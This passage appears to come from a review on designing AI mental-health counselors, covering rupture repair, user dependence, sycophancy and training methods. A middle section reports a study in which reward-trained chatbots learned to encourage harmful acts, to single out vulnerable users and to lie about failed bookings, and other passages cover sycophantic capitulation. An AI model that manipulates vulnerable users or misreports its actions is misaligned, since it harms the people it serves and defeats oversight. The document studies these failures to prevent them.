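4. The client replies according to that state. After a minor rupture, the client answers less fully, and after a major one, refuses to engage with the task.
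5. An observer model, which sees the dialogue but not the hidden state, judges whether there is a rupture. The counselor then continues, checks in briefly or begins a repair.

The rules in the third step are:

| Current state | What the counselor's message does | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Stings slightly (1) | Minor rupture |
| Intact | Stings clearly (2) | Major rupture |
| Minor rupture | Stings again | Major rupture |
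| Minor rupture | Doesn't sting, and at least partly responds to the strain or resolves the concern | Intact |
| Major rupture | Doesn't sting, and openly addresses the strain, or at least acknowledges it after changing the hurtful request | Repairing |
| Repairing | Stings again | Major rupture |
| Repairing | Doesn't sting, the concern is resolved, and the counselor has spent at least two turns here without a sting | Intact |

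The state stays the same if none of these conditions applies. A single apology can't end a major rupture, because the client needs at least two more turns to regain trust.

The client also remembers how earlier ruptures ended. If s is the score for a sting, its effective score is:

- s, for a trigger that the counselor has not yet dealt with
- max(0, s − 1), for a trigger that the counselor has partly dealt with
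- 0, for a trigger that a full repair has settled

For example, a remark that scores 2 would normally cause a major rupture. If the counselor has partly dealt with that trigger, the remark counts as 1 and causes only a minor rupture.

When the observer detects a minor rupture, the counselor checks in for one turn, perhaps by asking whether the user wants to do the activity differently. For a major rupture, it pauses the CBT work and pursues four repair goals:

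1. **Attend.** Say what seems to have changed in the conversation, and ask how it was for the client.
2. **Explore.** Help the client say what hurt.
3. **Contribution.** Acknowledge the counselor's specific part in it, and help the client express the hurt or say what they want instead.
4. **Task.** Agree on how to continue.

The counselor then records what it has learned and revises the rest of the plan. If the client objected to how the counselor used a technique, the counselor keeps the technique but carries it out differently. It considers a different technique only if the client refused the activity itself.

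### What ALLY's results mean

Chai and colleagues ran 228 sessions. The observer detected 57 of 59 major ruptures and 95 of 117 minor ones within two turns. It also raised 29 false alarms, about one for every five ruptures it detected. The client's alliance was intact again after 55 of 57 major ruptures, and 223 of the 228 sessions completed their plan.

A judge model rated counseling quality from 0 to 6 and gave the full system an average of 4.84 in a subset of 100 sessions. The average fell to 4.22 without repair and to 4.66 with repair but no revision of the plan. However, the judge was GPT-6 Luna, which had also written the dialogues.

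Twenty licensed therapists then rated 20 randomly chosen episodes, with five therapists reading each one. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average ratings were 3.72 for the plausibility of the client's reaction, 3.52 for the repair plan, 3.54 for the counselor's responses during the repair and 3.63 for the revised plan. Only 10% of ratings were 1 or 2. These scores look better than those in Lee's study but aren't comparable, because the therapists answered different questions about longer conversations.

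The high rates of detection and repair would probably not hold with real people, because ALLY's simulated clients show strain through markers adapted from the 3RS and forgive the counselor once it meets conditions set by the rules. The results show that the system works as designed. The four repair goals are still a reasonable starting point for a real counselor.

### One repair from first withdrawal to changed plan

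Laura, one of ALLY's simulated clients, works at a daycare center. She forgot to bring a movie she had promised the children and has felt like "the worst instructor ever" since. She wants to be able to make a mistake without taking it as proof that she is terrible at her job. The counselor plans to use a continuum, a line between two extremes on which clients place their experiences so that they judge those experiences less harshly.

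Laura answers fully for nine turns. The counselor then asks which part of her job she would like to look at, such as planning activities. She replies, "I don't know. Maybe planning activities." Her hidden state has changed to a minor rupture, but the observer misses it. The counselor asks what good planning would look like, and Laura writes, "Never mind. I'm probably just bad at this anyway." This is a major rupture, and the observer detects it.

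The counselor stops the exercise, points out that Laura stepped back and judged herself, and asks how the question or the exercise felt to her. She says the conversation seemed to have moved from her self-criticism to how she could do her job better. Her answer explains what hurt, so the counselor can skip the second repair goal.

Next, the counselor acknowledges that it steered Laura toward planning, and that asking her to define good planning when she was already unsure may have made this worse. Laura agrees and asks for help with how she comes to judge her whole ability by one mistake. The counselor offers several ways to continue. She chooses to go back over the day of the movie slowly, and asks the counselor to check with her before changing direction.

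The counselor keeps the continuum but rewrites the next four goals. Instead of measuring how competent Laura is at work, the continuum now runs from "I forgot the movie" to "I'm the worst instructor there," so she can see how quickly she goes from one thought to the other. When the counselor later suggests practicing between sessions, Laura agrees to try it once, as long as the practice is about noticing her self-criticism rather than improving her work.

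By the end, Laura can see the jump more clearly, but "I'm bad at this" still feels true. The repair restored their cooperation but didn't solve her problem. A better observer might also have noticed her first vague answer and briefly checked in then, which might have prevented the major rupture.

A real user may be less forthcoming than Laura and say that nothing is wrong. ALLY's counselor accepts that answer and returns to the work. If the client soon pulls back again, the counselor offers a smaller step without asking about the relationship again. This is a good rule for an AI counselor because repeated questions about how the user feels toward it could cause another rupture.

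### Apologizing at once and giving in

A language model that has learned to please users can give in to a complaint before it understands it. Suppose Tom, a user with insomnia, writes, "This sleep diary is pointless and you're not listening." The counselor replies, "You're absolutely right, and I'm so sorry. Let's forget the diary." Tom may calm down, but the counselor still doesn't know what was wrong, and Tom has learned that he can get out of difficult tasks by getting angry.

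In 3RS terms, the counselor has acknowledged its part and changed the task without inviting Tom to say what he thinks. Its behavior also resembles the marker for deference, a form of withdrawal. One expert in Lee's study criticized a chatbot for "trying to frantically repair" the relationship only after being told it didn't sound genuine.

A better reply is specific and leaves the decision open: "I've brought up the diary three times, even though you'd said it was a strain. What has keeping it been like?" Tom might explain that he checks the clock every time he wakes, which makes him more anxious. The counselor could then suggest that he fill in the diary from memory at breakfast, without looking at the clock overnight. If he wants to stop keeping the diary, the counselor should drop it and ask what he would rather try.

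ALLY's clients set 75 limits on how the counselor should do something and only 17 on what it should do. The simulator's design probably exaggerates this difference, because its triggers concern how a request is made. But the distinction is useful, because a counselor that abandons an exercise at the first complaint may be dropping something the user only wanted done differently.

If a user is angry because the counselor refused to endorse a dangerous plan, the counselor can apologize for being abrupt but should still refuse.

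### When the user simply leaves

Someone who is annoyed with an AI counselor can close the app at any time, while a client who is annoyed with a human therapist usually has another appointment and is often reluctant to cancel it. When a user leaves, the AI counselor can't tell whether they are hurt, bored or busy. ALLY doesn't simulate this problem, because its clients have no way to leave. Its sessions normally end when the plan is finished or the conversation reaches its maximum length.

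More attempts at repair may not keep people from leaving therapy. *You can't really have a relationship with them* is a case study of Morgan, a teenager who dropped out. Her therapist tried to repair ruptures about 21 times per session, mostly without success. When Morgan asked about his age or his work, he usually avoided the question, and once told her, "this is more about you than about me." An AI counselor should answer a reasonable question about itself plainly before asking why the user wants to know.

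Because the user may not come back, the counselor should respond to the first signs of withdrawal with a short check-in, such as "Is this helping, or should we do something else?" If two attempts at repair fail, a sensible default is to stop trying to repair the relationship, ask whether the user would like a different kind of help, and explain how to reach a person. Lee and colleagues also suggest handing the conversation to a human clinician when the strain continues.

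If the user has agreed to receive messages, the counselor can send one after a strained session. It might write, "I pushed for details yesterday when you'd said you were tired. If you come back, we can start somewhere else." It should not say that it misses the user or ask why they left. If they return a month later, it can mention the problem once and let them choose whether to discuss it.

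## Preventing dependence

Some users become dependent on an AI counselor, meaning that their reliance on it displaces their own coping or their relationships with other people. Heavy use alone isn't dependence. Someone who writes to a counselor every night for a month after a bereavement, but also starts seeing friends again, is relying on it without being dependent.

### How therapy handles reliance

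Therapists expect some reliance, especially early on, when a client may have little confidence left. *Patients' care dependency in mental health care* (Geurtzen, Keijsers and colleagues, 2018) cites Berk and Parker's argument that "some degree of dependence is necessary" for therapy to work, but that dependence can also undermine clients' belief in their ability to manage alone.

Researchers developed a questionnaire on dependence in treatment and gave it to 742 Dutch outpatients. Its final 18 items cover deference to the therapist ("I present all my decisions to my therapist"), need for contact, and a lack of perceived alternatives ("Only my therapist can help me with my problems"). Patients who saw no alternatives were the most likely to describe themselves as dependent on their treatment (r = .60).

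Geurtzen and colleagues had also written items such as "My therapist really understands me", but dropped them because they seemed to describe a healthy bond. Those items correlated only weakly (.24) with how dependent patients considered themselves. Designers therefore shouldn't treat a user's fondness for the counselor as a sign of dependence.

Patients with higher dependency scores had somewhat more symptoms (r = .21), but they also rated the alliance higher (r = .28 to .33 for its three parts). The study measured everything only once, so it can't show whether dependence made people worse or whether people in a worse state needed more help. In *Negative Effects of a Multimodal Inpatient CBASP Program*, patients who reported depending on their therapist also had worse results, but 61% of the sample had a personality disorder, which could explain both the dependence and the worse results.

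The ordinary limits of therapy give clients practice managing alone. A session ends after about an hour, and the client has to cope until the next one. In time-limited therapy, the therapist and client know roughly when treatment will finish, and they can use the last sessions to plan for setbacks.

There is little direct evidence that these limits make clients more independent. *Investigating Care Dependency and Its Relation to Outcome (ICARE)* (Glanert, Sürig and colleagues, 2021) comes closest. It followed 100 patients through an eight-week day program for depression in Germany. Between weeks 2 and 8, the patients' scores on the same dependency questionnaire fell by 0.60 standard deviations. The belief that there were no alternatives fell most (0.70) and the need for contact fell least (0.33).

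The study had no comparison group in open-ended treatment. Patients' depression also fell, so they may have needed their therapists less simply because they felt better. But the results show that dependence can decrease while people are still getting intensive help.

### What an always-available counselor lacks

An AI counselor is available at any hour, with no wait between sessions and no final appointment. Geurtzen and colleagues list round-the-clock help among the suggested causes of care dependency, but their study didn't test this.

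Users value an AI counselor's constant availability. For *Generative Confidants* (2026), Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine collected diaries, chats and interviews from 24 people who often used AI for emotional support. All 24 mentioned convenience, and one wrote that "it's there whenever I'm in trouble". This can help someone who is awake and frightened at three in the morning. But if the counselor answers every time, the person may never find out that they could have calmed down alone or called a sister.

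Financial incentives also differ. A therapist with a waiting list loses little when a client no longer needs help, but a company that sells subscriptions loses a customer. This is another reason not to judge an AI counselor by engagement.

Some users have no one else to turn to. Several of the people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed had stopped therapy because of the cost, or had moved away from both their therapist and their friends. Others had friends but didn't want to tire them with complaints. The researchers warn that apparent overreliance may reflect other support that failed or never existed. A safeguard that only takes the counselor away could leave these users without any support.

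### What the experiments found

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal matters, non-personal matters or whatever they liked. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use.

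The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. Fang and colleagues did report some differences between conditions in their March 2025 version, so early accounts of the study may be out of date.

People who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, because the researchers assigned the kind of conversation but not the amount. A breakup during the study, for example, could have made a participant both lonelier and more likely to talk to ChatGPT. Every group used the chatbot, so the study also can't show whether four weeks with it was better or worse than four weeks without.

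A trial at the University of British Columbia did include people without a chatbot. According to the university's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another new student they didn't know, talk to a chatbot named Sam, or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. The researchers designed Sam to act like a caring friend who listened, validated feelings and checked in.

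Only the students who texted another person became less lonely. Sam did no better than the journal on loneliness, though students felt less negative after talking to it than after journaling. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of kind words can't explain the result. Students were more likely to return the kindness when their partner was human. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suggests that people may need to give support as well as receive it.

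The researchers point out that the chatbot didn't make anyone lonelier. Students have many chances to meet people, so a chatbot might do more for an isolated older adult. The trial gives designers a reason not to advertise a counselor as a cure for loneliness, and to have it help users make contact with other people.

The most detailed evidence on personality comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning that it joked, simulated emotions, claimed to have had experiences, disclosed things about itself and acted invested in the user. As with activation capping, they did this by changing the model's activations (h) as it wrote:

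h ← h + λ × v

Here v is the direction in the activations that corresponds to relationship-seeking, and λ sets its strength. The five versions ranged from cold and formal (λ = −1) to intensely social (λ = +1). The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to a version and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

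At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging, by 11 points on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session this advantage had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the colder versions more engaging. Attachment grew, however. Sadness when conversations ended rose over the month, and it rose faster with the relationship-seeking versions, averaging 6 points higher than with the colder ones. Their users were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Yet after four weeks the two groups did not differ in emotional health or in loneliness and social connection.

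Kirk and colleagues also found that about 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they regard as an early signal of dependency. This pattern was more common among people who used a relationship-seeking version than among those who used a relationship-avoiding one, by about 4 people in every 100. The difference was about 9 in every 100 when the first group also discussed personal matters and the second discussed politics.

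These effects are modest, and "wanting" here means sadness when a conversation ends. This sadness rose mainly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access, so some of it may be ordinary regret that something was ending.

Attachment peaked at a moderate level of sociability, around λ = 0.5, and the most sociable version put people off. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, so making a typical model of that time somewhat more sociable would have moved it closer to the peak.

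Talking about personal matters instead of politics raised reliance by 8.6 points, while the relationship-seeking manner raised it by 2.7. A counselor can't avoid personal matters, so it will probably create some reliance whatever its manner. But it can avoid most of the behaviors that made these versions relationship-seeking, because nearly all of them were performances about the model itself. The experiment changed all these behaviors together, though, so it can't show which ones caused the attachment.

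### How emotional support grows out of ordinary use

People often start relying on AI for support without deciding to. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a worker who asks for help with a tense e-mail and ends up venting about a colleague. If the reply is kind, the worker may bring the next problem to the AI too. The researchers call this path dependence, meaning that an earlier choice makes the same choice more likely later and the alternatives less attractive.

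One person Vecchione and colleagues interviewed could not remember how it had started, and noticed it only when wondering, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?"

Shi and colleagues tested the idea with data from the 981 people in the ChatGPT experiment, who were asked to talk to the chatbot for about five minutes a day. At the start and end of the experiment, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI.

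| Assigned topic | Change in preference for humans | Change in preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | −10.3% | +11.6% |
| Open-ended | −5.4% | +9.5% |
| Non-personal | Negligible | Negligible |

The researchers assigned the topics at random, so this result is better evidence of causation than the link between heavy use and loneliness. But it shows what people said they would prefer, not whom they turned to. In the same experiment, the assigned topic had no significant effect on how much people socialized. Preferences may change before behavior does, or they may never affect it.

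Longer studies suggest that AI companionship can harm users but can't establish that it does. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, apparently because those users had less contact with people. The researchers corrected statistically for the 63% who did not return, but users chose how much to use the service, so other differences between them could explain the result.

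In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), Yuan, Zhang and colleagues compared the Reddit posts of people who used the companion app Replika with those of similar people who did not. After they began posting about Replika, users expressed more emotion and wrote more about other people, but they also wrote more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts. Something else in their lives could have led to both their use of Replika and those thoughts.

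### Choosing safeguards

None of these trials tested a safeguard against dependence, so a designer has to work one out from their findings and from how therapy works, then test it.

A daily time limit looks like a weak safeguard against dependence. Five to ten minutes a day was enough to increase attachment in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, and five minutes was enough to shift preferences in the ChatGPT study. A limit could also cut someone off during a crisis or send them to a less careful chatbot. Giving each conversation a natural end makes more sense. Once the user has decided what to do, the counselor can stop asking questions and suggest trying it. A service that does set a limit should tell users beforehand and never apply it when someone is in danger.

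Prompts to talk to other people have better indirect support, since texting a peer reduced students' loneliness. But the researchers in that trial provided the peer. A chatbot that asks "Have you thought about talking to a friend?" leaves the user to find someone, and the question may hurt a user who has no friends. Shi and colleagues want AI systems to regularly encourage users to share their concerns with someone they know or with a professional, but they don't test whether such prompts work.

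A useful prompt would name a small step and a person the user has already mentioned: "You said your cousin always makes you laugh. Would you like help writing to her?" The message could just ask how the cousin is, since giving support may matter as much as getting it. For users who have nobody, a service could offer a moderated peer group or introduce willing users to each other, which is closer to what the UBC researchers did.

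*The Agony of Opacity* (2025) proposes letting users decide in advance how an AI should respond if they are in trouble, including when it should encourage them to turn to other people. A user might write, "If I've been on here three nights running, ask whether I've called my brother." Because the user asked for the question, it should feel less like a brush-off. This idea is also untested.

Practice between sessions gives users a chance to cope without the counselor. Someone who asks for help before every difficult phone call could agree to plan the next call alone, make it, and discuss it afterward. Glanert and colleagues suggest that growing confidence in one's own abilities might reduce dependence, but they did not measure this. The practice has to take place away from the counselor, because an exercise that the user can do only in the app, with the counselor guiding every step, may teach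 them to rely on the app.

Fading support means gradually helping the user less as they learn to handle problems themselves. In the first week, the counselor might suggest three ways to answer a critical boss. By the fourth week, it might ask, "What would you say to him?" and comment on the answer. It can also space out its check-ins from weekly to monthly, and make them more frequent again if the user gets worse. The German day program didn't compare gradual with sudden endings, so its results don't show which schedule is best. The counselor should withdraw only help the user no longer needs, and it should stay just as friendly, because otherwise the user may learn that getting better makes it colder.

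A counselor should let people leave without guilt, questions or a last-minute offer. This is the easiest safeguard to justify, because the alternative is manipulation. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) gives the example of a message, "You'll lose everything," that used a person's attachment to press them to keep an account. At the end of a conversation, a counselor might say, "You've got a plan for tomorrow, so this is a good place to stop. Good night."

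The work as a whole can have an ending too. For example, the counselor and user could agree at the start to work on sleep for six weeks and then review progress. At the review, they would write down what helped, what early warning signs to watch for and whom to contact if those signs appear. The user can still come back, but the counselor should ask what they want to work on this time so that the sessions don't become an indefinite nightly chat.

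Limiting what the counselor remembers is less promising. Shi and colleagues recommend capping memory across emotional conversations, arguing that familiarity speeds up attachment. But when Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some participants a model with access to their earlier chats, they found mostly null effects. A cap would also erase the goals and plans that make practice and fading possible.

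### When distance feels like rejection

A counselor kept formal and distant to prevent dependence can apparently still hurt users by how it says goodbye. At the end of their month-long experiment, Kirk and colleagues offered participants a chance to say goodbye to the AI, and 44% took it. Among those who had used the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterward, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

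People who are already attached to an AI have more to lose from safety restrictions. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) used interviews and diaries to study 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. It found that safety restrictions caused conflict when they disrupted those relationships. Such restrictions may still be right, but a sudden change in the AI's tone can seem like punishment for confiding in it.

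Suppose a user named Elena writes, "You're the only one I can talk to." A distancing counselor replies, "I'm an AI and can't replace human connection. Please reach out to a friend or a professional." This is true, but Elena has just said she has nobody to reach out to. A relationship-seeking counselor replies that it treasures their talks and will always be there, which gives her a reason to stop looking for other people to talk to.

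A better reply acknowledges Elena's loneliness and encourages her to confide in other people too: "That sounds lonely. I'm glad you could say it here, and I'd like you to have people to say it to as well. Who was the last person you felt at ease with?" If she answers "nobody, ever," the counselor should not rephrase the question. It can help with tonight's problem first and return to the subject when she is calmer.

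### Measuring dependence

Hours of use are easy to record but don't show whether the counselor has displaced other parts of the user's life. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that existing measures of AI dependence did not match participants' own sense of being dependent. Session length seemed less informative than how often they used a chatbot and how their use had changed over time.

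A usable measure would follow the definition of dependence and ask about three things, at the start and every four weeks:

- **Reliance:** agreement, from 1 to 7, with statements adapted from the care dependency questionnaire, such as "Only this counselor can help me with my problems." Statements about feeling understood stay out, for the reason Geurtzen and colleagues gave.
- **Own coping:** of the last ten difficult moments, how many the user first tried to handle alone or with another person.
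- **Contact:** how many conversations the user had with friends or family in the past week.

The service would look for users whose reliance on the app rises while their coping or contact with other people falls. It would compare each user with their own starting point, so that it does not attribute isolation to the app when someone already had few friends before using it.

Small changes in the reliance score may be measurement error. In the Dutch research, total scores had a standard deviation (SD) of 1.01, and a small group of patients who answered twice within two weeks gave similar answers (r = .80). The usual formula for the smallest change that is unlikely to be error is:

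1.96 × SD × √(2 × (1 − r)) = 1.96 × 1.01 × √0.40 ≈ 1.25

A rise of about 1.25 points is therefore a sensible first threshold, until a team has tested the adapted statements on its own users.

The table shows invented results for two users, Priya and Owen, who both spend five hours a week with the same counselor.

| Measure | Priya, start | Priya, week 8 | Owen, start | Owen, week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
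| Hours per week | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Times opened per week | 6 | 5 | 8 | 40 |
| Reliance (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Difficult moments first handled alone or with someone else (of 10) | 4 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Conversations with friends or family per week | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 |

Priya and Owen spend the same number of hours with the counselor, so a report on hours would show no difference between them. Priya has a few long sessions in which she rehearses conversations, and then she has those conversations. Owen now asks the counselor before he answers a message, chooses a meal or decides whether to be annoyed with someone. His reliance has risen by 1.7 points, and both his coping and his contact with people have fallen.

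The counselor should respond to these results by talking to Owen rather than locking him out. It might write, "You've been checking more of your decisions with me lately, and you've mentioned your brother less. Has something changed?" Owen may say that it's just easier this way, and they could then pick some decisions for him to make alone. But he may instead say that his brother, the person he used to call, is in intensive care. He would then have lost support for a reason unrelated to the counselor, and cutting back its help that week would be a mistake.

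## Training these dispositions into a model

Developers can't write a counselor's replies in advance for every user, so they can only make good replies more likely. The four main ways to do this, from least to most expensive, are writing a system prompt, fine-tuning the model on example conversations, training it on preferences or rewards, and training it on a written statement of character with the reasons behind it.

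### Writing a system prompt

A system prompt guides a model's replies without changing the model. Developers often add a few sample exchanges, which is called few-shot prompting. They can also have the software look up relevant guidance during the conversation and insert it into the prompt.

*Large Language Model-Powered Conversational Agent Delivering Problem-Solving Therapy (PST) for Family Caregivers* (Wang, Carrington and colleagues, 2025) compared four set-ups that used these techniques to deliver problem-solving therapy, in which the client picks a concrete problem and works out practical steps. The first gave GPT-4o instructions and examples for this therapy. The second added motivational interviewing, which draws out the client's own reasons for change. The third also looked up instructions for tracing the events, thoughts and feelings that led to a behavior. The fourth used similar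 prompts with Llama 3 instead of GPT-4o.

Twenty-eight caregivers talked to all four in random order, for five minutes and at least eight turns each. They then rated the alliance on four questions scored from 0 to 10. The average totals were 29.6, 31.9, 32.2 and 32.5 out of 40, and did not differ significantly (p = .52). Total empathy ratings did not differ significantly either.

This suggests that adding more techniques to a decent prompt may not change how users rate the alliance. It doesn't show that prompts make no difference, because all four set-ups included examples that clinicians had helped to prepare, and there was no plain model for comparison. The study could also reliably detect only a fairly large difference, and people often discussed different problems with different set-ups. The written comments were more informative. Some people never got the suggestions they wanted, because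 the counselor was still exploring the problem when the eight turns ran out.

A prompt can set the length of replies, the order of steps and the limits of the service, but the user's messages can override it. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) used prompts to give three small open models various personas, then told the models to ignore any role-play and answer as their real selves. The models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Someone using an AI counselor could have the same effect by writing, "Drop the therapist act and just tell me I'm right."

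### Fine-tuning on example conversations

In the simplest kind of fine-tuning, called supervised fine-tuning, developers collect conversations with good replies and train the model to reproduce them. For each reply, the training tries to reduce this quantity:

loss = −[log p(word 1) + log p(word 2) + …]

Each p is the probability the model assigned to the next word of the example, given everything before it. As the loss falls, replies like the examples become more likely, with or without a system prompt.

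Training on examples works well for traits that are visible in the text, such as short replies, tentative reflections and one question at a time. But the model also learns whatever else the examples have in common. If every warm reply in the collection also agrees with the user, the model learns to agree as well, even if the developers wanted only the warmth.

Developers increasingly use simulated dialogues as training examples because transcripts of real therapy are private and uneven in quality, and clinicians' time is expensive. Maiya and colleagues had each model talk to a copy of itself in the same persona, producing 2,000 ten-turn conversations.

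Simulated dialogues are cheap to produce, and developers can include situations that are rare in real transcripts. But the dialogues also reproduce the tendencies of the models that wrote them. A model trained only on dialogues from the rupture simulator ALLY, whose simulated clients forgive according to fixed rules, might respond as if every repair works. A team should therefore include repairs that fail and users who leave, and have clinicians correct a large share of the dialogues before training.

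### Learning from preferences and rewards

Preference training uses two replies to the same message, one better than the other. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which compares the model with a copy from before training:

m = log[p(better) ÷ p₀(better)] − log[p(worse) ÷ p₀(worse)]

loss = −log σ(β × m)

Here p is the probability of a whole reply under the current model, and p₀ is its probability under the earlier copy. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to the earlier copy. At the start of training, m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, the value Maiya and colleagues used, the loss falls to 0.31 once m reaches 10.

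This calculation depends only on the difference between the two replies, so preference training can teach distinctions that single examples leave unclear, such as the one between warmth and agreement. It can also teach the wrong distinction. For example, if the better reply is usually longer, the model may just learn to write more.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so no pairs are needed. The scores can come from a clinician, a judge model or the user. Users' ratings are free and plentiful, but they tend to favor sycophancy, as they did in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Users also rate a reply before they know how it will turn out. Someone who has just agreed to face a feared situation may feel worse that night and better a month later, and a rating given that night misses the improvement.

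### What happens when users supply the reward

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this danger by training a small Llama 3 model over several rounds on feedback from simulated users. The model already had safety training. Another model played the users and gave positive or negative feedback. In one setting, the users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs again.

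When all the users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to encourage drug use, theft and violence. The researchers then made only some users easy to exploit by giving them backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when these were just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognize and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

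A calculation with invented numbers shows why training favors this behavior. Suppose 98% of users are robust and 2% are vulnerable. The table gives the share of each group who would approve of the reply.

| What the counselor does | Robust users who approve | Vulnerable users who approve | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions every harmful plan | 80% | 20% | 78.8% |
| Endorses every harmful plan | 30% | 90% | 31.2% |
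| Endorses only vulnerable users' plans | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

Targeting vulnerable users earns the highest score, but by only 1.4 points. A company that watched its average rating would see a slight improvement.

Two obvious remedies were disappointing. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data, and the chatbot therapist did better on some safety tests but remained harmful. They also had a judge model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behavior from borderline conversations that the judge let through. In another setting, a booking assistant that had learned to lie about failed bookings stopped lying when the filter was used, but talked users out of booking instead.

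The study is two years old and used small models, and simulated users may reward bad advice more reliably than people do. Still, vulnerable people probably make up more than 2% of a counselor's users. Developers should use ratings to find conversations that a clinician should read, and leave the ratings out of the training reward.

### Where sycophancy enters

Many researchers have blamed sycophancy on preference training, because people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. Two studies from late 2026 tested this by measuring sycophancy in open models at successive stages of training. Both include the base model, which has only learned to predict text and has not yet been fine-tuned into an assistant.

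*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, November 2026) tested three families of models for sycophancy, including giving in to rebuttals, agreeing with users' opinions and being overly supportive in personal advice. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. One of the largest increases came later, during OLMo 3's reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Its agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points, although that stage didn't reward approval.

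On personal advice, supervised fine-tuning usually caused the biggest increase in sycophancy. The three models' scores rose from 41–53% in the base models to 75–84%. However, the test counts validating a user's emotions and avoiding direct guidance as sycophancy, and a good counselor often does both, so part of the increase may be a supportive manner.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, published in October, argue that the word covers two behaviors with different origins. They gave 13 versions of models from five families multiple-choice questions, and measured both how firmly a model held its answer and how far a user's claim moved it:

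push = lead of the model's answer before the claim − lead after it

A model switches to the answer a user suggests only if the user's claim shifts it toward that answer by at least as much as its original answer led. Suppose a base model's original answer leads by 1 and the claim shifts the model by 1.5, so it switches. If a trained model's original answer leads by 6, the claim can shift it by 3 and the model will still keep that answer. Counting changed answers would make the trained model look harder to influence, even though the claim shifted it twice as far.

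A claim in the question already influenced every base model's answers, and more so when it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But when a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the base models mostly kept their correct answers, and every trained version gave them up more often. When the user instead named a wrong answer, the trained versions switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had first answered correctly.

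The two studies disagree about base models under pressure. Yang and colleagues found them highly likely to abandon correct answers, and less likely to do so after supervised fine-tuning. Differences between the tests may explain the disagreement. Yang's team used increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with reasons and citations, and had a judge model grade free-form answers, which base models often garble. Yao's team used a bare objection and measured the probabilities of the answer letters. A base model might well keep its answer after a bare objection but change it when given an argument.

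The two studies agree more about preference training. In both, it made Tülu 3 less likely to give in to pushback and an OLMo model more likely to, so its effect seems to depend on the data. But Yao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Blank and others in which the tendency to give in grew mainly during preference training. Preference training may also affect models indirectly, because models that had already been through it generated much of the fine-tuning data in Yang's study.

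Correcting the reward is therefore not enough to keep an AI counselor from becoming sycophantic. A team that buys or generates example conversations should also check them for sycophancy before training, and test the model after each stage to see where the problem appeared.

### Training on a character and its reasons

Example replies show a model what to do in particular situations. A written statement of character, which developers often call a constitution, can also describe what the counselor values and why. This may help in situations the examples don't cover. Anthropic trains its model with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long description of the values and behavior it intends for the model.

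Companies publish few details of how they do this, so Maiya and colleagues built an open version with three stages:

1. They wrote about ten statements in the first person for each persona, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter."
2. A larger model answered questions with the constitution in its system prompt, and the small model answered them without it. DPO then trained the small model to prefer the larger model's answers.
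3. The small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held the 2,000 conversations with itself. The researchers fine-tuned it on both.

The third stage helped the persona last. In one test, the original model gave the first answer in its usual manner, the user wrote, "Tell me more," and the trained model replied. A classifier then judged whether the reply was in the new persona. On a scale where 1 is perfect, models that completed all three stages scored .86 to .95, compared with .66 to .84 for models that stopped after the second.

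Two of the 11 personas resemble choices that the designer of an AI counselor faces. The "loving" persona is gentle and validates feelings, while the "flourishing" persona is candid and tells hard truths. Training on either made a Llama model less inclined to be arrogant, but the flourishing model moved further from sycophancy and the loving model became more contemplative and gentle. Small differences in a constitution's wording can apparently produce measurable differences in manner.

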